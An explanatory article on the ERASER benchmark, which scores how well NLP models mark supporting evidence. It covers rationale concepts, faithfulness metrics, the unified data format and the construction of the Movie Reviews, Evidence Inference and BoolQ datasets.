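# The ERASER benchmark and datasets of human-annotated rationales in natural language processing

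## What ERASER is and the ideas it rests on

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is a benchmark for natural language processing. It tests whether a program that classifies text can also identify the words that support its answer. Seven researchers from Northeastern University and Salesforce Research released a preprint, *ERASER* (2019), on 8 November 2019. The finished paper, *ERASER* by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), appeared in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The benchmark contains seven English datasets, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and encyclopedia passages, in which people have marked the supporting text. It also provides two families of scores, one that compares a model's marks with people's marks and one that estimates how far the model depended on the text it marked.

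By 2019 neural networks dominated the field, and nobody could tell from their millions of parameters why a network had chosen one label over another. Many groups had proposed ways to explain the predictions, but according to DeYoung and colleagues, each line of work used its own datasets, aims and measures, which made progress hard to track. In announcing *ERASER*, Salesforce gave another reason that no standard test had emerged, which was that "interpretability" can mean different things in different tasks. Salesforce, which sponsored the work, also called the suite the first effort to standardise language tasks for this purpose, but the paper makes a narrower case that does not depend on that claim.

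### Marking the evidence

A sentiment classifier has to label this film review positive or negative: "The opening drags, but the cast is superb and I laughed until the credits rolled." The correct label is positive. Software first splits the review into tokens, the units a model processes, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. This review has 17 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop.

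A rationale is a piece of the input text that a person or a model has marked as supporting the label, such as "the cast is superb" in this example. It is also called a "highlight", or an "extractive rationale" because its words come straight from the input. ERASER uses only rationales, not free-text explanations, which consist of new sentences such as "The reviewer liked the acting and found the film funny, which outweighs a slow start." A free-text explanation can state how the pieces of evidence combine, which a highlight cannot. But highlights are easier to compare automatically because a program can count the tokens they share, whereas two free-text explanations may give the same reason in different words.

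Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight" to "rationale", partly because researchers use "rationale" for several different things and partly because the word suggests that a model chooses words with human-like intention. "Rationale" is still the usual term for historical reasons.

### From hints for the learner to models that mark their own evidence

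Rationales were introduced to the field as a way to get more information from human annotators. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, reasoned that someone who labels a film review has already found the telling phrases, so highlighting them should take little extra effort. The highlights would help with credit assignment, which here means working out which of the hundreds of words in a long review justify its label, since the label alone doesn't show this.

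Their method worked by deletion. For each marked review they made contrast copies, each with one rationale cut out. They then trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that adds up a learned weight for every word present, under an extra condition:

y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

Here x is the original review, v a contrast copy, w the list of word weights, y the label (+1 for positive, −1 for negative) and μ a margin. Some violations of the margin are allowed. In the running example, one contrast copy would read "The opening drags, but and I laughed until the credits rolled", and the positive score must fall by at least μ when the praise of the cast is removed.

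With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking only half of the training reviews already gave 91.7%. One annotator, an author of the paper, marked all the training rationales, so the gain reflects one person's way of marking. Cutting the rationales out of the training reviews made an ordinary classifier worse, which suggests that they covered much of the useful evidence. Training on the rationales alone made it worse still, so the unmarked text held useful evidence too. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, later built a probabilistic model of how an annotator chooses what to mark, and ERASER's film-review data come from that line of work. ERASER's designers also used deletion, but to evaluate trained models rather than to alter the training data.

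The next step was to have the model produce the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, joined two neural networks. The first, which they call the generator, picks words from the input. The second, the encoder, predicts the label from those words and nothing else. No human rationales enter the training. The two networks learn together by minimising, on average, a cost with three parts:

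(prediction − label)² + λ₁ · (number of words selected) + λ₂ · (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The first term pushes the generator towards words that suffice for the prediction. The second keeps the selection short, the third keeps it in connected phrases, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two terms. In the film review, selecting "the cast is superb" takes four words and two switches. Selecting "cast", "superb" and "laughed" takes three words but six switches.

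Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had given separate star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. In about a thousand of these reviews, people had also labeled which sentences discussed which aspect. Of the words the model selected for appearance, 96.3% fell inside sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a baseline that selected by attention weights and 38.3% for a linear classifier. All three selected 13 or 14% of the text. The model's result is strong, but the test is lenient because a word counts as correct if it appears anywhere in a sentence about the right aspect.

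### Hard and soft selection

The scheme of Lei and colleagues uses hard selection, in which the part of the model that makes the prediction receives only the selected text. In soft selection, that part receives the whole input, and each token gets an importance score. A soft method might give "superb" 0.4, "laughed" 0.3 and "the" 0.01, and a display would shade the words accordingly. Such scores can easily be obtained from attention weights, which a network already computes when it mixes information between words, or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input.

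Soft scores are harder to interpret than the shading suggests. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that in modern networks the internal representation of a word may carry information from every other word in the text. When the network assigns a weight to "superb", the representation at that position may also contain information from "laughed" and "drags". The weight then reflects an unknown mix of words, so shading only "superb" misleads the reader.

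Hard selection avoids that problem, but it is awkward to train. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual training by small adjustments does not pass through it. Lei and colleagues sampled selections at random and averaged the results, a procedure that Jain and colleagues describe as high in variance and sensitive to its settings. Their own alternative, FRESH, separates the stages:

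1. An ordinary classifier, trained on full texts, supplies soft importance scores.
2. A simple rule, such as keeping the highest-scoring tokens, turns the scores into a snippet.
3. A fresh classifier trains on the snippets alone and makes the final prediction.

The guarantee holds even if the soft scores in the first stage are misleading, because it concerns only the last classifier, which received only the extracted text. Jain and colleagues call the result faithful by construction. Jain and co-author Byron Wallace also worked on ERASER.

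### Plausibility and faithfulness

Two standards for explanations recur throughout this work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece from a few months earlier in the same year, criticizes researchers for often conflating the two and shows that an explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other.

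An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is easier to produce. Suppose a second network, trained on explanations written by people, generates a reason for each of the classifier's predictions. For the film review, it writes that the reviewer praises the cast, but the classifier may have predicted "positive" because the word "credits" happened to occur mostly in favourable reviews. The explanation reads well because the second network was trained to imitate human explanations, and nothing in that training tied it to the classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending and mistakes such an explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

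For the opposite case, suppose the selector in a hard-selection model always highlights the first token when it favours "positive" and the last token when it favours "negative", and the predictor learns this code. For the film review, the highlight is "The". It meets the usual standard of faithfulness because the predictor received nothing else, but a person learns nothing from it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it could occur in real systems, they trained a separate classifier on the positions of the selected tokens, without the words. On film reviews with two possible labels, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier reached 69.1% accuracy with positions from a model of the Lei type and 54.2% with positions from FRESH. The positions therefore carry some information about the label, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that this does not prove that the predictors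 use it.

Hard selection can also produce a sensible-looking highlight that hides the real reason for a prediction. The same paper gives an invented review, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short," which a model wrongly labels negative. The selector has learned a correlation between "Iran" and bad reviews, but its training also rewards highlights like those people choose, and people avoid giving such a reason. So it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". The highlight is exactly what the predictor received, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label. The example illustrates an incentive and is not evidence of how often models act on it. But it shows that the guarantee of being "faithful by construction" covers the predictor's input and not the selector's reasons. ERASER's designers accepted the guarantee, and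 for their hard-selection baselines they report agreement with human rationales but no faithfulness scores.

Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. It also argues that the correct answers should not matter, because a model's mistakes need explaining too. Suppose a classifier labels the running example negative because of its first three words, "The opening drags". Those words are the faithful rationale, but an overlap score would give them zero because they share no evidence with a human rationale for "positive". Overlap with human marks therefore measures plausibility, and ERASER needs separate scores for faithfulness, computed from the model's own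 behaviour.

The opinion piece also argues for measuring faithfulness by degree. Any explanation simplifies the model it describes, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch, and every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no test. ERASER's faithfulness scores, which were already public by then, are at least numbers on a scale.

### Sufficient and comprehensive rationales

Human rationales also differ in how much evidence they include. A sufficient rationale contains enough evidence to justify the label without the rest of the text. "The cast is superb" is sufficient for "positive". A comprehensive rationale contains all the supporting evidence, so the annotator must also mark "I laughed until the credits rolled". "The opening drags" belongs in neither, since it counts against the label.

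Most annotators stop before marking all the evidence, often because they are instructed to. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to mark enough to give convincing support and told them they need not go out of their way to mark everything. This is reasonable for training a classifier, but it causes problems when the marks are used to test a model. If the annotator marked only the remark about the cast and a model marks only the one about the laughter, the overlap is zero although the model found real evidence. The ERASER team therefore paid annotators to mark comprehensive rationales for parts of some test sets.

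ERASER's terms are easy to confuse because "comprehensive" describes a human annotation, while "comprehensiveness" is one of the benchmark's scores for models. The score is the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the rationale is removed from the input, so higher is better. "Sufficiency" also has two meanings. As a score, it is the fall in probability when only the rationale remains, so lower is better. Both words began as requirements for a good rationale. According to Jain and colleagues, Lei's group asked that rationales be sufficient, short and coherent, and Yu and co-workers added in 2019 that they should contain all the relevant information.

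A sufficiency score shows whether a snippet is enough for the model to reach its prediction, but not whether the model relied on that snippet when given the full text. Salesforce overstates this when it describes sufficiency as the extent to which the model actually used the rationale. A classifier might predict "positive" from "the cast is superb" alone, yet rely mostly on the mention of laughter when given the full review.

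### The shared suite as a model

The idea of gathering scattered datasets into one benchmark came from work on general language understanding. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and inference between sentences. It drew its data from existing datasets that researchers already accepted as challenging. Users ran their systems on the test data and uploaded the predictions to a website, which scored each task and averaged the scores into one number for a public ranking.

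GLUE soon became too easy. By early July 2019, little more than a year after its release, the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert people (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Its replacement, *SuperGLUE*, kept the single score and the ranking but used eight harder tasks. Later that year, ERASER also included two of these tasks, the yes/no questions of BoolQ and the reading-comprehension questions of MultiRC.

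Like GLUE, ERASER reuses established datasets, but it does not combine the results into a single score. Averaging accuracy on sentiment and question answering loses detail, but both scores are the same kind of quantity. How well a model's highlights agree with human highlights and how much the model depends on its own highlights are different kinds of quantity, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Salesforce therefore states that no single metric covers what makes good supporting evidence. ERASER also faced a practical problem that GLUE did not. A GLUE task requires only an input and an answer, while a dataset of rationales must also record where in the text the evidence is. Some of the seven source datasets recorded this in their own ways, and others did not record it at all.

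## One record format for seven datasets

The seven datasets cover different tasks. In Movie Reviews, a system labels a review positive or negative. In Evidence Inference, it reads the report of a medical trial and decides whether a treatment significantly raised, significantly lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, FEVER contains claims to check against source texts, and MultiRC contains questions about short passages, each with several proposed answers. CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions that require common sense. In e-SNLI, the system decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open.

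DeYoung and colleagues turned all seven datasets into classification tasks with one decision per record. A MultiRC question with five proposed answers becomes five records, each labeled true or false. A CoS-E question becomes one record with five possible labels. The faithfulness scores subtract one probability of the predicted label from another, so every task must have a fixed set of labels.

### What a record holds

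Each dataset comes as a compressed archive with a folder of documents and three lists of records, for training, validation and testing. The lists are in JSONL, a plain-text format in which each line is one record with named fields. Two short programs from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, read these files and so show the names of the fields. Hugging Face's *eraser multi rc* reads the MultiRC files and Hugging Face's *movie rationales* reads the film reviews. Between them they use four main fields:

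- `annotation_id` identifies the record.
- `query` holds what the system must answer or judge, such as a question or a claim.
- `classification` holds the correct label.
- `evidences` holds the human rationale. Each piece of evidence has a `docid`, which names the document, and a `text`, which repeats the marked words.

As an example, take an invented claim about an invented lake. The document, in a file called `Marrow_Lake`, has four sentences:

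```
Marrow Lake lies in the north of the island .
It froze over in 1963 .
Its deepest point is 41 metres down .
In 1987 skaters crossed the ice from shore to shore .
```

The record for the claim would look like this, spread over several lines for legibility:

```
{
  "annotation_id": "claim_0417",
  "query": "Marrow Lake has never frozen .",
  "classification": "refuted",
  "evidences": [
    [ {"docid": "Marrow_Lake",
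       "text": "It froze over in 1963 ."} ],
    [ {"docid": "Marrow_Lake",
       "text": "In 1987 skaters crossed the ice from shore to shore ."} ]
  ]
}
```

The printed record leaves out the position of each piece of evidence. The positions are needed because a phrase can occur twice in a document and the overlap scores compare tokens at particular positions. Counting from 0, the first piece covers tokens 10 to 15 and the second covers tokens 24 to 34.

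The `docid` is stored with each piece of evidence, not once per record, so one record can have evidence in two documents. This is necessary for e-SNLI because DeYoung and colleagues stored the two sentences of each pair as separate documents, and annotators often marked words in both.

Keeping the documents in their own folder also saves space. MultiRC has 32,091 records but only 539 passages, about 60 records per passage. The converted copy described in Hugging Face's *Eraser MultiRC* repeats the passage in every record and takes up 63.65 MB, while the download is 1.67 MB. Compression accounts for part of the difference.

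The `evidences` field is a list of groups, and each group is a list of pieces. This nesting keeps alternative sets of evidence separate. In the invented record, either sentence refutes the claim by itself, so each has its own group. If refuting the claim required both sentences, they would share a group.

The distinction affects scoring. Suppose a system marks only the sentence about 1963. If the two groups are alternatives, the system has found a complete set of evidence. If a program merges them into one list, the system has found 6 of 17 marked tokens, a recall of 35%. The two Hugging Face programs do not show whether ERASER's own files use groups for alternatives, because the MultiRC program reads only the first group in each record and the film-review program merges all the groups.

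### Tokens and sentences

Token positions identify the same words only if everyone splits the text the same way. If one program split "Marrow" into two tokens, every later position would shift by one, and tokens 10 to 15 would start at the full stop before "It". DeYoung and colleagues therefore tokenised all the datasets with spaCy, a general-purpose language-processing library, and used SciSpacy, its version for scientific text, for the trial reports in Evidence Inference. The Hugging Face sample of MultiRC has spaces between tokens, even before a full stop, and a line break after each sentence, so users can recover the tokens by splitting at whitespace, without running spaCy again.

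Many models split text into their own tokens. BERT, a language model used in several of ERASER's baselines, breaks rare words into smaller pieces, so a team that uses it has to map the model's selections back to ERASER's tokens before scoring.

The same library split the documents into sentences, except in CoS-E and e-SNLI, whose texts are too short for the division to matter. Sentence boundaries matter in the others because most of the datasets have whole sentences as rationales, and some baseline models select sentences rather than words.

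### What a system submits

A system's predictions go into another JSONL file, with a slightly different layout from the file of correct answers. For each record, a full submission contains:

- the predicted label;
- the rationale, as a set of token spans, as an importance score for every token, or as both;
- the probability of the predicted label given the full text;
- the probability of the same label with the rationale removed;
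- the probability of the same label given the rationale alone.

For the lake claim, a system might predict "refuted" with probability 0.95 and mark tokens 10 to 15. Without that sentence the probability might be 0.90, and with only that sentence it might be 0.93. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.05 and sufficiency 0.02. Comprehensiveness is low because the sentence about the skaters still refutes the claim.

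When a system gives importance scores, ERASER averages faithfulness scores over five rationale lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. Each record therefore needs eleven runs of the model: one on the full text, five with the top tokens removed and five with only those tokens kept.

The scoring program reads these probabilities from the file and never needs the model itself, so it works with almost any kind of system. Reichel (2022), in *Measuring explainability in hate speech detection using the HateXplain dataset*, a seminar talk at TU Wien, applied it to a detector that matches text against rules a person can inspect. The rules gave him marked words but no importance scores. Because the program skips any score whose inputs are missing, he could still report the two overlap scores, one for spans and one for tokens.

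The format also fit his work badly in places. A rule either matches or does not, so its "probability" is always 0 or 1, and the faithfulness scores for a single sentence are no longer graded. His dataset has rationales for hateful and offensive posts but none for normal ones, and he had to write the "normal" class into ERASER's code by hand. He listed rewriting the scores to remove the special input format as one of his next steps.

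He also listed three ways to "remove" a rationale: replace its words with a marker for an unknown word, delete them from the sentence, or mask them in the graph that his rules search. Each could give a different probability. The scoring program receives only that probability, so two teams can submit figures that look comparable even though they removed the text differently.

ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations, reimplements ERASER's overlap scores with a simpler format. It stores a rationale as a list of zeros and ones, one per token, so that marking "hate you" in "I hate you" gives 0, 1, 1. The list is easier to produce than a nested record, but it does not show where one span ends and the next begins. If an annotator marks two neighbouring phrases separately, the list shows one long phrase. ferret accordingly measures overlap across the whole text, whereas ERASER matches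 span against span, and the two results need not agree.

### Splits and public test sets

Each dataset has training, validation and test splits, and DeYoung and colleagues kept the source documents in each split separate "to avoid contamination". MultiRC has 60 records per passage, so dividing its records at random would put nearly every test passage in the training data as well. A model could then learn which sentences of a passage tend to be evidence and use this at test time. Separating FEVER's documents took more work because several documents can be relevant to one claim. To ensure that no document appeared in two splits, DeYoung and colleagues used a graph algorithm that finds groups of connected items.

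For six of the datasets, the document counts of the three splits add up to the number of distinct documents, as they should if the splits share no documents. BoolQ's splits add up to 7,904 documents, but only 7,026 are distinct. The overlap already existed between BoolQ's original training and validation sets, and DeYoung and colleagues preserved it. No question appears in two splits, but a test question can be about an article that the system saw in training.

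They also published all the test sets, including the correct labels and the human rationales. They say this was partly because they did not regard the "correct" metrics as settled. With the rationales public, any researcher, not just the organisers, can compute a different score on the same data or check whether an existing one behaves sensibly.

Nothing prevents a team from tuning its system to the test set or accidentally training on it. DeYoung and colleagues planned to collect more human annotations on held-out portions of some datasets so that they could later offer evaluation on hidden data.

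Publishing the benchmark also affected which data it could use. BoolQ and MultiRC were already part of SuperGLUE, so ERASER's test sets for them come from the original validation sets. For FEVER, ERASER splits the original validation set into new validation and test sets, because releasing evidence for the original test set would have undermined the document-search part of that task. An existing model tuned on BoolQ's official validation questions has therefore already been tuned on ERASER's test questions.

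### What one format gains and loses

With one format, a researcher can write a single program to read all seven datasets and another to score results on them. New datasets can be added in the same layout. However, in Salesforce's announcement, DeYoung and colleagues report that no single model adapted well to the range of input lengths and rationale sizes, and their baselines differ from dataset to dataset. Their figures show that these lengths and sizes vary widely. Document lengths are averages over all splits, and the other columns describe the training data.

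| Dataset | Tokens per document | Pieces of evidence per record | Tokens per piece | Share of document marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | 1.3 | 39.3 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 1.0 | 110.2 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | 327 | 1.5 | 31.3 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | 303 | 2.3 | 21.5 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | 28 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 27.3% |

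A typical piece of evidence is a 110-token paragraph in BoolQ and one or two words in e-SNLI. The record stores both as token spans, without showing whether the annotator could choose single words or only whole sentences. In the lake record, "It" and the full stop count as evidence just as much as "froze". A system that marks only "froze over" has arguably found the best evidence, but it covers two of the six marked tokens, too few for ERASER to count the spans as a match. The same selection might score perfectly in a dataset with word-level marks.

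The dataset sizes are also easy to misread. DeYoung and colleagues' overview lists 911,938 training examples for e-SNLI, but their detailed breakdown shows that this is the number of documents. There are 549,309 training records, since each record uses two documents, one for each sentence in the pair.

Every record needs evidence at a known place in the text, so DeYoung and colleagues deleted CoS-E questions whose rationales they could not trace back to the text, and Evidence Inference questions without any located evidence. They also left out FEVER's third class, "not enough information", because its claims have no supporting or refuting passage to mark. ERASER therefore does not test whether a system can recognise that a text contains no evidence, which a fact-checker would need to do.

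Because ERASER uses only highlights, it also drops the free-text explanations that came with CoS-E and e-SNLI. For CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues say this restriction is "for now". The loss is greatest when the answer depends on knowledge that the text does not state. If a question asks where a person would find many pine trees and the correct answer is "forest", an annotator can highlight "pine trees", but the question does not mention that pines grow in forests.

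## The long-document datasets: Movie Reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ

In Movie Reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the average document is longer than 512 tokens, the most BERT can process at once. Highlights are most useful in long documents, because a reader can quickly check a one-sentence input but not a full trial report. Long documents also make evidence harder to find and more expensive to mark. The datasets' creators had handled these problems differently, so the ERASER team changed each dataset in a different way.

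The number of records in each split, according to the detailed breakdown by DeYoung and colleagues, is as follows:

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 1,600 | 150 + 50 | 200 | 1,999 |
| Evidence Inference | 7,958 | 972 | 959 | 2,411 |
| BoolQ | 6,363 | 1,491 | 2,817 | 7,026 |

### Movie Reviews

The reviews come from a collection by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee, who took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews from the archive of the Internet Movie Database. The 312 reviewers wrote them all before 2002, and none contributed more than 20 reviews to either class. Pang and Lee kept only reviews with a rather high or rather low numerical rating and labeled each one by its rating. Zaidan and colleagues call this selection arguably artificial because it leaves out lukewarm reviews. The task is still not trivial, because most of the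 reviews mix praise, criticism and plain description, and a mostly critical review can end by recommending the film.

Zaidan and colleagues collected the rationales by asking annotators to highlight the words and phrases that "would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it if the review was negative. Annotators could skim sections where they expected little evidence, such as plot summaries. Papers with Code's *Movie Reviews* reproduces the examples that came with the data, with the marked words in brackets. In "the romance was enchanting", only "enchanting" is marked. In a negative review that lists a woman in peril, a confrontation and an explosion, "Yawn. Yawn. Yawn." is marked but the list of clichés is not.

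These are span-level rationales, which means that an annotator can mark any stretch of text, from one word to several sentences.

Pang and Lee had divided the 2,000 reviews into ten folds of 200. One annotator marked rationales in the first nine, and Zaidan and Eisner kept the tenth as a blind test set, for which they needed only the labels. ERASER uses the first eight folds for training, the ninth for validation and the tenth for testing. Its test set also needs rationales, so DeYoung and colleagues had new annotators mark all the evidence in the tenth fold.

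They did the same for 50 reviews in the validation fold. This probably explains why their paper's overview lists 200 validation reviews but the detailed breakdown lists 150, with a separate row for the 50 that have exhaustive rationales. According to Hugging Face, the released files contain 200 validation reviews and 199 test reviews, one fewer test review than in either table in the paper.

In the 150 validation reviews with the original marks, rationales cover 7.5% of the text, with about eight spans per review and 6.6 tokens per span. In the 50 with exhaustive marks, they cover 19.1%, with about twelve spans per review and 12.8 tokens per span. A system trained on ERASER's film reviews learns from one person's partial highlights but is tested against other people's much fuller ones. If it highlights about 9% of each review, as the training annotator did, it can recover at most half of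 a rationale that covers 19%. Low recall on this test set may reflect the change in instructions more than a failure to recognise evidence.

### Evidence Inference

Randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments at random, are the main evidence on whether a treatment works. Researchers publish more than 100 reports of such trials a day on average, and the organisations that summarise them for doctors can't keep up. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of full trial reports with questions about their findings, built to support automatic summaries.

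Each question, called a prompt, has three parts: an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. In one example, the intervention is the diabetes drug liraglutide and the comparator is rosiglitazone, another diabetes drug. Patients in both groups also took a third drug, glimepiride. The outcome is the ratio of proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, to insulin. The correct label, out of three, is "significantly decreased", and the rationale is a sentence reporting that reductions in the ratio were greater with liraglutide than with rosiglitazone or placebo. That sentence contains both "reductions" and "greater", so a system that looks for words of increase or decrease has to handle both.

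The label gives the direction of the change, not whether the treatment was good for patients, and it depends on the prompt. In one trial, infliximab made no significant difference to menstrual pain compared with placebo, but it significantly increased the use of painkillers. In the dataset, 67% of reports have at least two prompts with different labels. The evidence also changes with the prompt, so a method that highlights the same words as important for every prompt about a report cannot do well.

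Marking such evidence takes medical knowledge, so Lehman and colleagues hired doctors. One doctor wrote the prompts for a report, answered them and marked a supporting passage for each. A second doctor independently answered the same prompts and marked evidence, and a third checked the results. The team rejected 1,106 of the 3,525 articles it considered, mainly because they did not describe a randomised trial. The dataset has 10,137 prompts for the remaining 2,419 reports.

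The doctors worked from the full reports because the abstract often leaves out the relevant result. The marked evidence was in the abstract only 40.5% of the time. In ERASER's version, roughly 1 in 75 of a report's tokens is part of the rationale. The evidence often looks like a sentence, but the doctors could start and stop a marked passage anywhere.

Lehman and colleagues also tested how much finding the evidence matters. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (how many of the system's answers for a label are correct) with recall (how many of that label's cases it finds), and averaged it over the three labels. The results on the test set were:

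| What the system received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full report and prompt, best model | 0.520 |
| Full report and prompt, simple neural network | 0.440 |
| Prompt only | 0.472 |
| Report only | 0.324 |
| The doctors' marked evidence, neural network | 0.739 |

When the system received the evidence directly, its score rose by more than 20 points, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right passage. It is more troubling that a model given only the prompt came within five points of the best model given the report, and beat the simple network given the whole report. Lehman and colleagues suggest that some kinds of treatment tend to go with significant findings, so the prompt reveals part of the answer. A fairly good label score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a system used the report at all, which is a strong reason to score its rationales separately.

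ERASER's version differs little from the original. The doctors' evidence often differed in character encoding from the text of the report, so Lehman and colleagues had used approximate string matching to find its position, which did not work for every passage. DeYoung and colleagues dropped the prompts without located evidence, which removed 248 prompts and eight reports.

They also had medical professionals mark all the evidence for some validation and test prompts. The annotators marked 504 pieces of evidence for the 101 validation prompts in this group, about five per prompt, compared with 1.3 in the ordinary validation data. The share of the report that counts as evidence rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. Trial reports evidently support the same finding in several places, and doctors who had to mark one supporting passage usually marked no more.

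*Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) later added 25% more annotations to the dataset and introduced stronger baseline models. ERASER's counts match the original release, so scores on ERASER's version and on 2.0 are not directly comparable.

### BoolQ

BoolQ differs from the other two datasets because its original task was short. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, wanted yes/no questions that people had actually asked, since annotators who write questions to order tend to produce ones that need only surface-level reading. They took anonymised queries to the Google search engine and kept those that were long enough and began with a word such as "did", "is" or "can". If one of the first five search results was a Wikipedia page, an annotator received the question and the page and did three things:

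1. Decide, before seeing the page, whether the question was clear and asked for a fact.
2. Find a passage in the article that contained enough information to answer it.
3. Mark the answer as "yes" or "no".

One BoolQ question is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" The passage says that this ice hockey team reached the finals once and lost to the Pittsburgh Penguins in 2016. It never states that the Sharks have not won, so a reader has to infer that the answer is "no". Clark and colleagues found that the passage directly confirmed or denied the question in only 38.7% of a sample of cases, and the others required some further inference.

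The original BoolQ dataset has about 16,000 questions, each with only the chosen passage, which averages 108 tokens. Clark and colleagues discarded the rest of each article because another paragraph might give a conflicting answer, and because short inputs allowed them to use existing models for inference between sentences.

ERASER needed the article text that BoolQ had discarded, because a system given only the passage an annotator chose as evidence has nothing left to find. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had to put each passage back into its Wikipedia article, but BoolQ recorded neither the articles nor the dates on which they were collected. Wikipedia's text changes constantly, so the current version of a page might no longer contain the passage.

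They used a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018 as the closest substitute. For each question, a program searched for the paragraph most similar to the original passage. It scored similarity using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, with 100 meaning identical texts. If the best match scored below 90, they removed the question. This threshold allows small edits, such as a corrected date, but excludes rewritten paragraphs.

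After matching, the whole article became the document and the matched paragraph became the rationale. The input grew from 108 tokens to an average of 3,583, while the question and its answer stayed the same. The rationale is one continuous block of about 110 tokens and covers 6.6% of the article on average. This is higher than the 3% obtained by dividing 110 by 3,583, presumably because the published figure averages the shares of individual articles, so short articles raise it.

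The matching removed roughly 15% of the questions. The original training and validation sets had about 12,600 in total, and ERASER's breakdown has 10,671 (another table in the same paper gives 10,661). The threshold removed the questions whose passages had changed most between the two copies of Wikipedia, so the loss was not random. Questions from pages on current events or running television series were probably removed more often than questions from pages on settled history.

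The conversion also brought back the problem that Clark and colleagues had avoided. Another paragraph in the article may contradict the chosen passage, yet the label comes from that passage alone. Perhaps more often, another paragraph supports the same answer. The opening of a Wikipedia article commonly summarises what later sections explain, but the annotator had to choose only one passage. To reduce this second problem, DeYoung and colleagues collected comprehensive rationales for some of the test articles.

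Using the whole article also changed what some questions require. In 6.6% of the sampled cases, the answer depended on something the passage did not mention. One question asks whether speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The passage reports that she competed in the 2018 Olympic trials, and the annotator inferred "no" because the passage would have mentioned it if she had qualified. That inference is reasonable for someone reading only the passage, but a system given the whole article has to check that no other paragraph says she qualified, and a highlight cannot show that it did so.

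BoolQ's rationales are also coarse. In the Sharks example, one sentence settles the question, but the whole paragraph counts as evidence.

The labels also have some errors. Each question has a single annotator's answer. When three of the paper's authors checked 110 examples, they agreed with 90% of the answers. Of the eleven they disputed, six were debatable and five were plain mistakes.

### Reading more than 512 tokens

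BERT is limited to 512 tokens because it marks each token's position in the text by adding a learned vector, or list of numbers, and it has vectors for only 512 positions. A longer text has to be shortened or split. The amount of computation is a further obstacle because BERT compares every token with every other token. Reading a trial report of 4,761 tokens in one piece would take about 86 times as many comparisons as reading a text of 512.

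For their soft-selection baseline, DeYoung and colleagues split long texts into pieces and restarted the position count at the beginning of each piece. An average film review needs two pieces, and an average trial report needs ten. BERT processed the pieces separately, and an LSTM then processed BERT's output from beginning to end. An LSTM handles a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory, so it has no fixed maximum length. DeYoung and colleagues hoped it would learn to make up for the breaks between pieces.

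This worked for the film reviews, but they could not run BERT on the much longer texts of BoolQ and Evidence Inference, so there they used GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector wherever it appears, whereas BERT's vector for a word depends on the words around it. In the invented findings "pain was lower with the drug than with placebo" and "pain was lower with placebo than with the drug", "lower" has the same GloVe vector, so the LSTM alone has to determine from word order which group did better. It has to do this while processing thousands of irrelevant tokens, with fewer than 8,000 training prompts to learn from.

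The hard-selection baseline based on the work of Lei and colleagues also used GloVe on these two datasets, and on FEVER, which has short documents but many more records. Only the pipeline baselines kept BERT for the longest documents. In these, one model judges separately whether each sentence is evidence, and another predicts the label from the selected sentences. Since a single sentence rarely exceeds BERT's 512-token limit, document length no longer matters. For the trial reports, DeYoung and colleagues used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific text.

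Reading one sentence at a time has a disadvantage, because some evidence makes sense only in context. A trial report might state that "this difference was not significant" and name the outcome in the previous sentence. A model given only the second sentence cannot determine which prompt that sentence answers. The method suits BoolQ even less, since the human rationale there is a whole paragraph.

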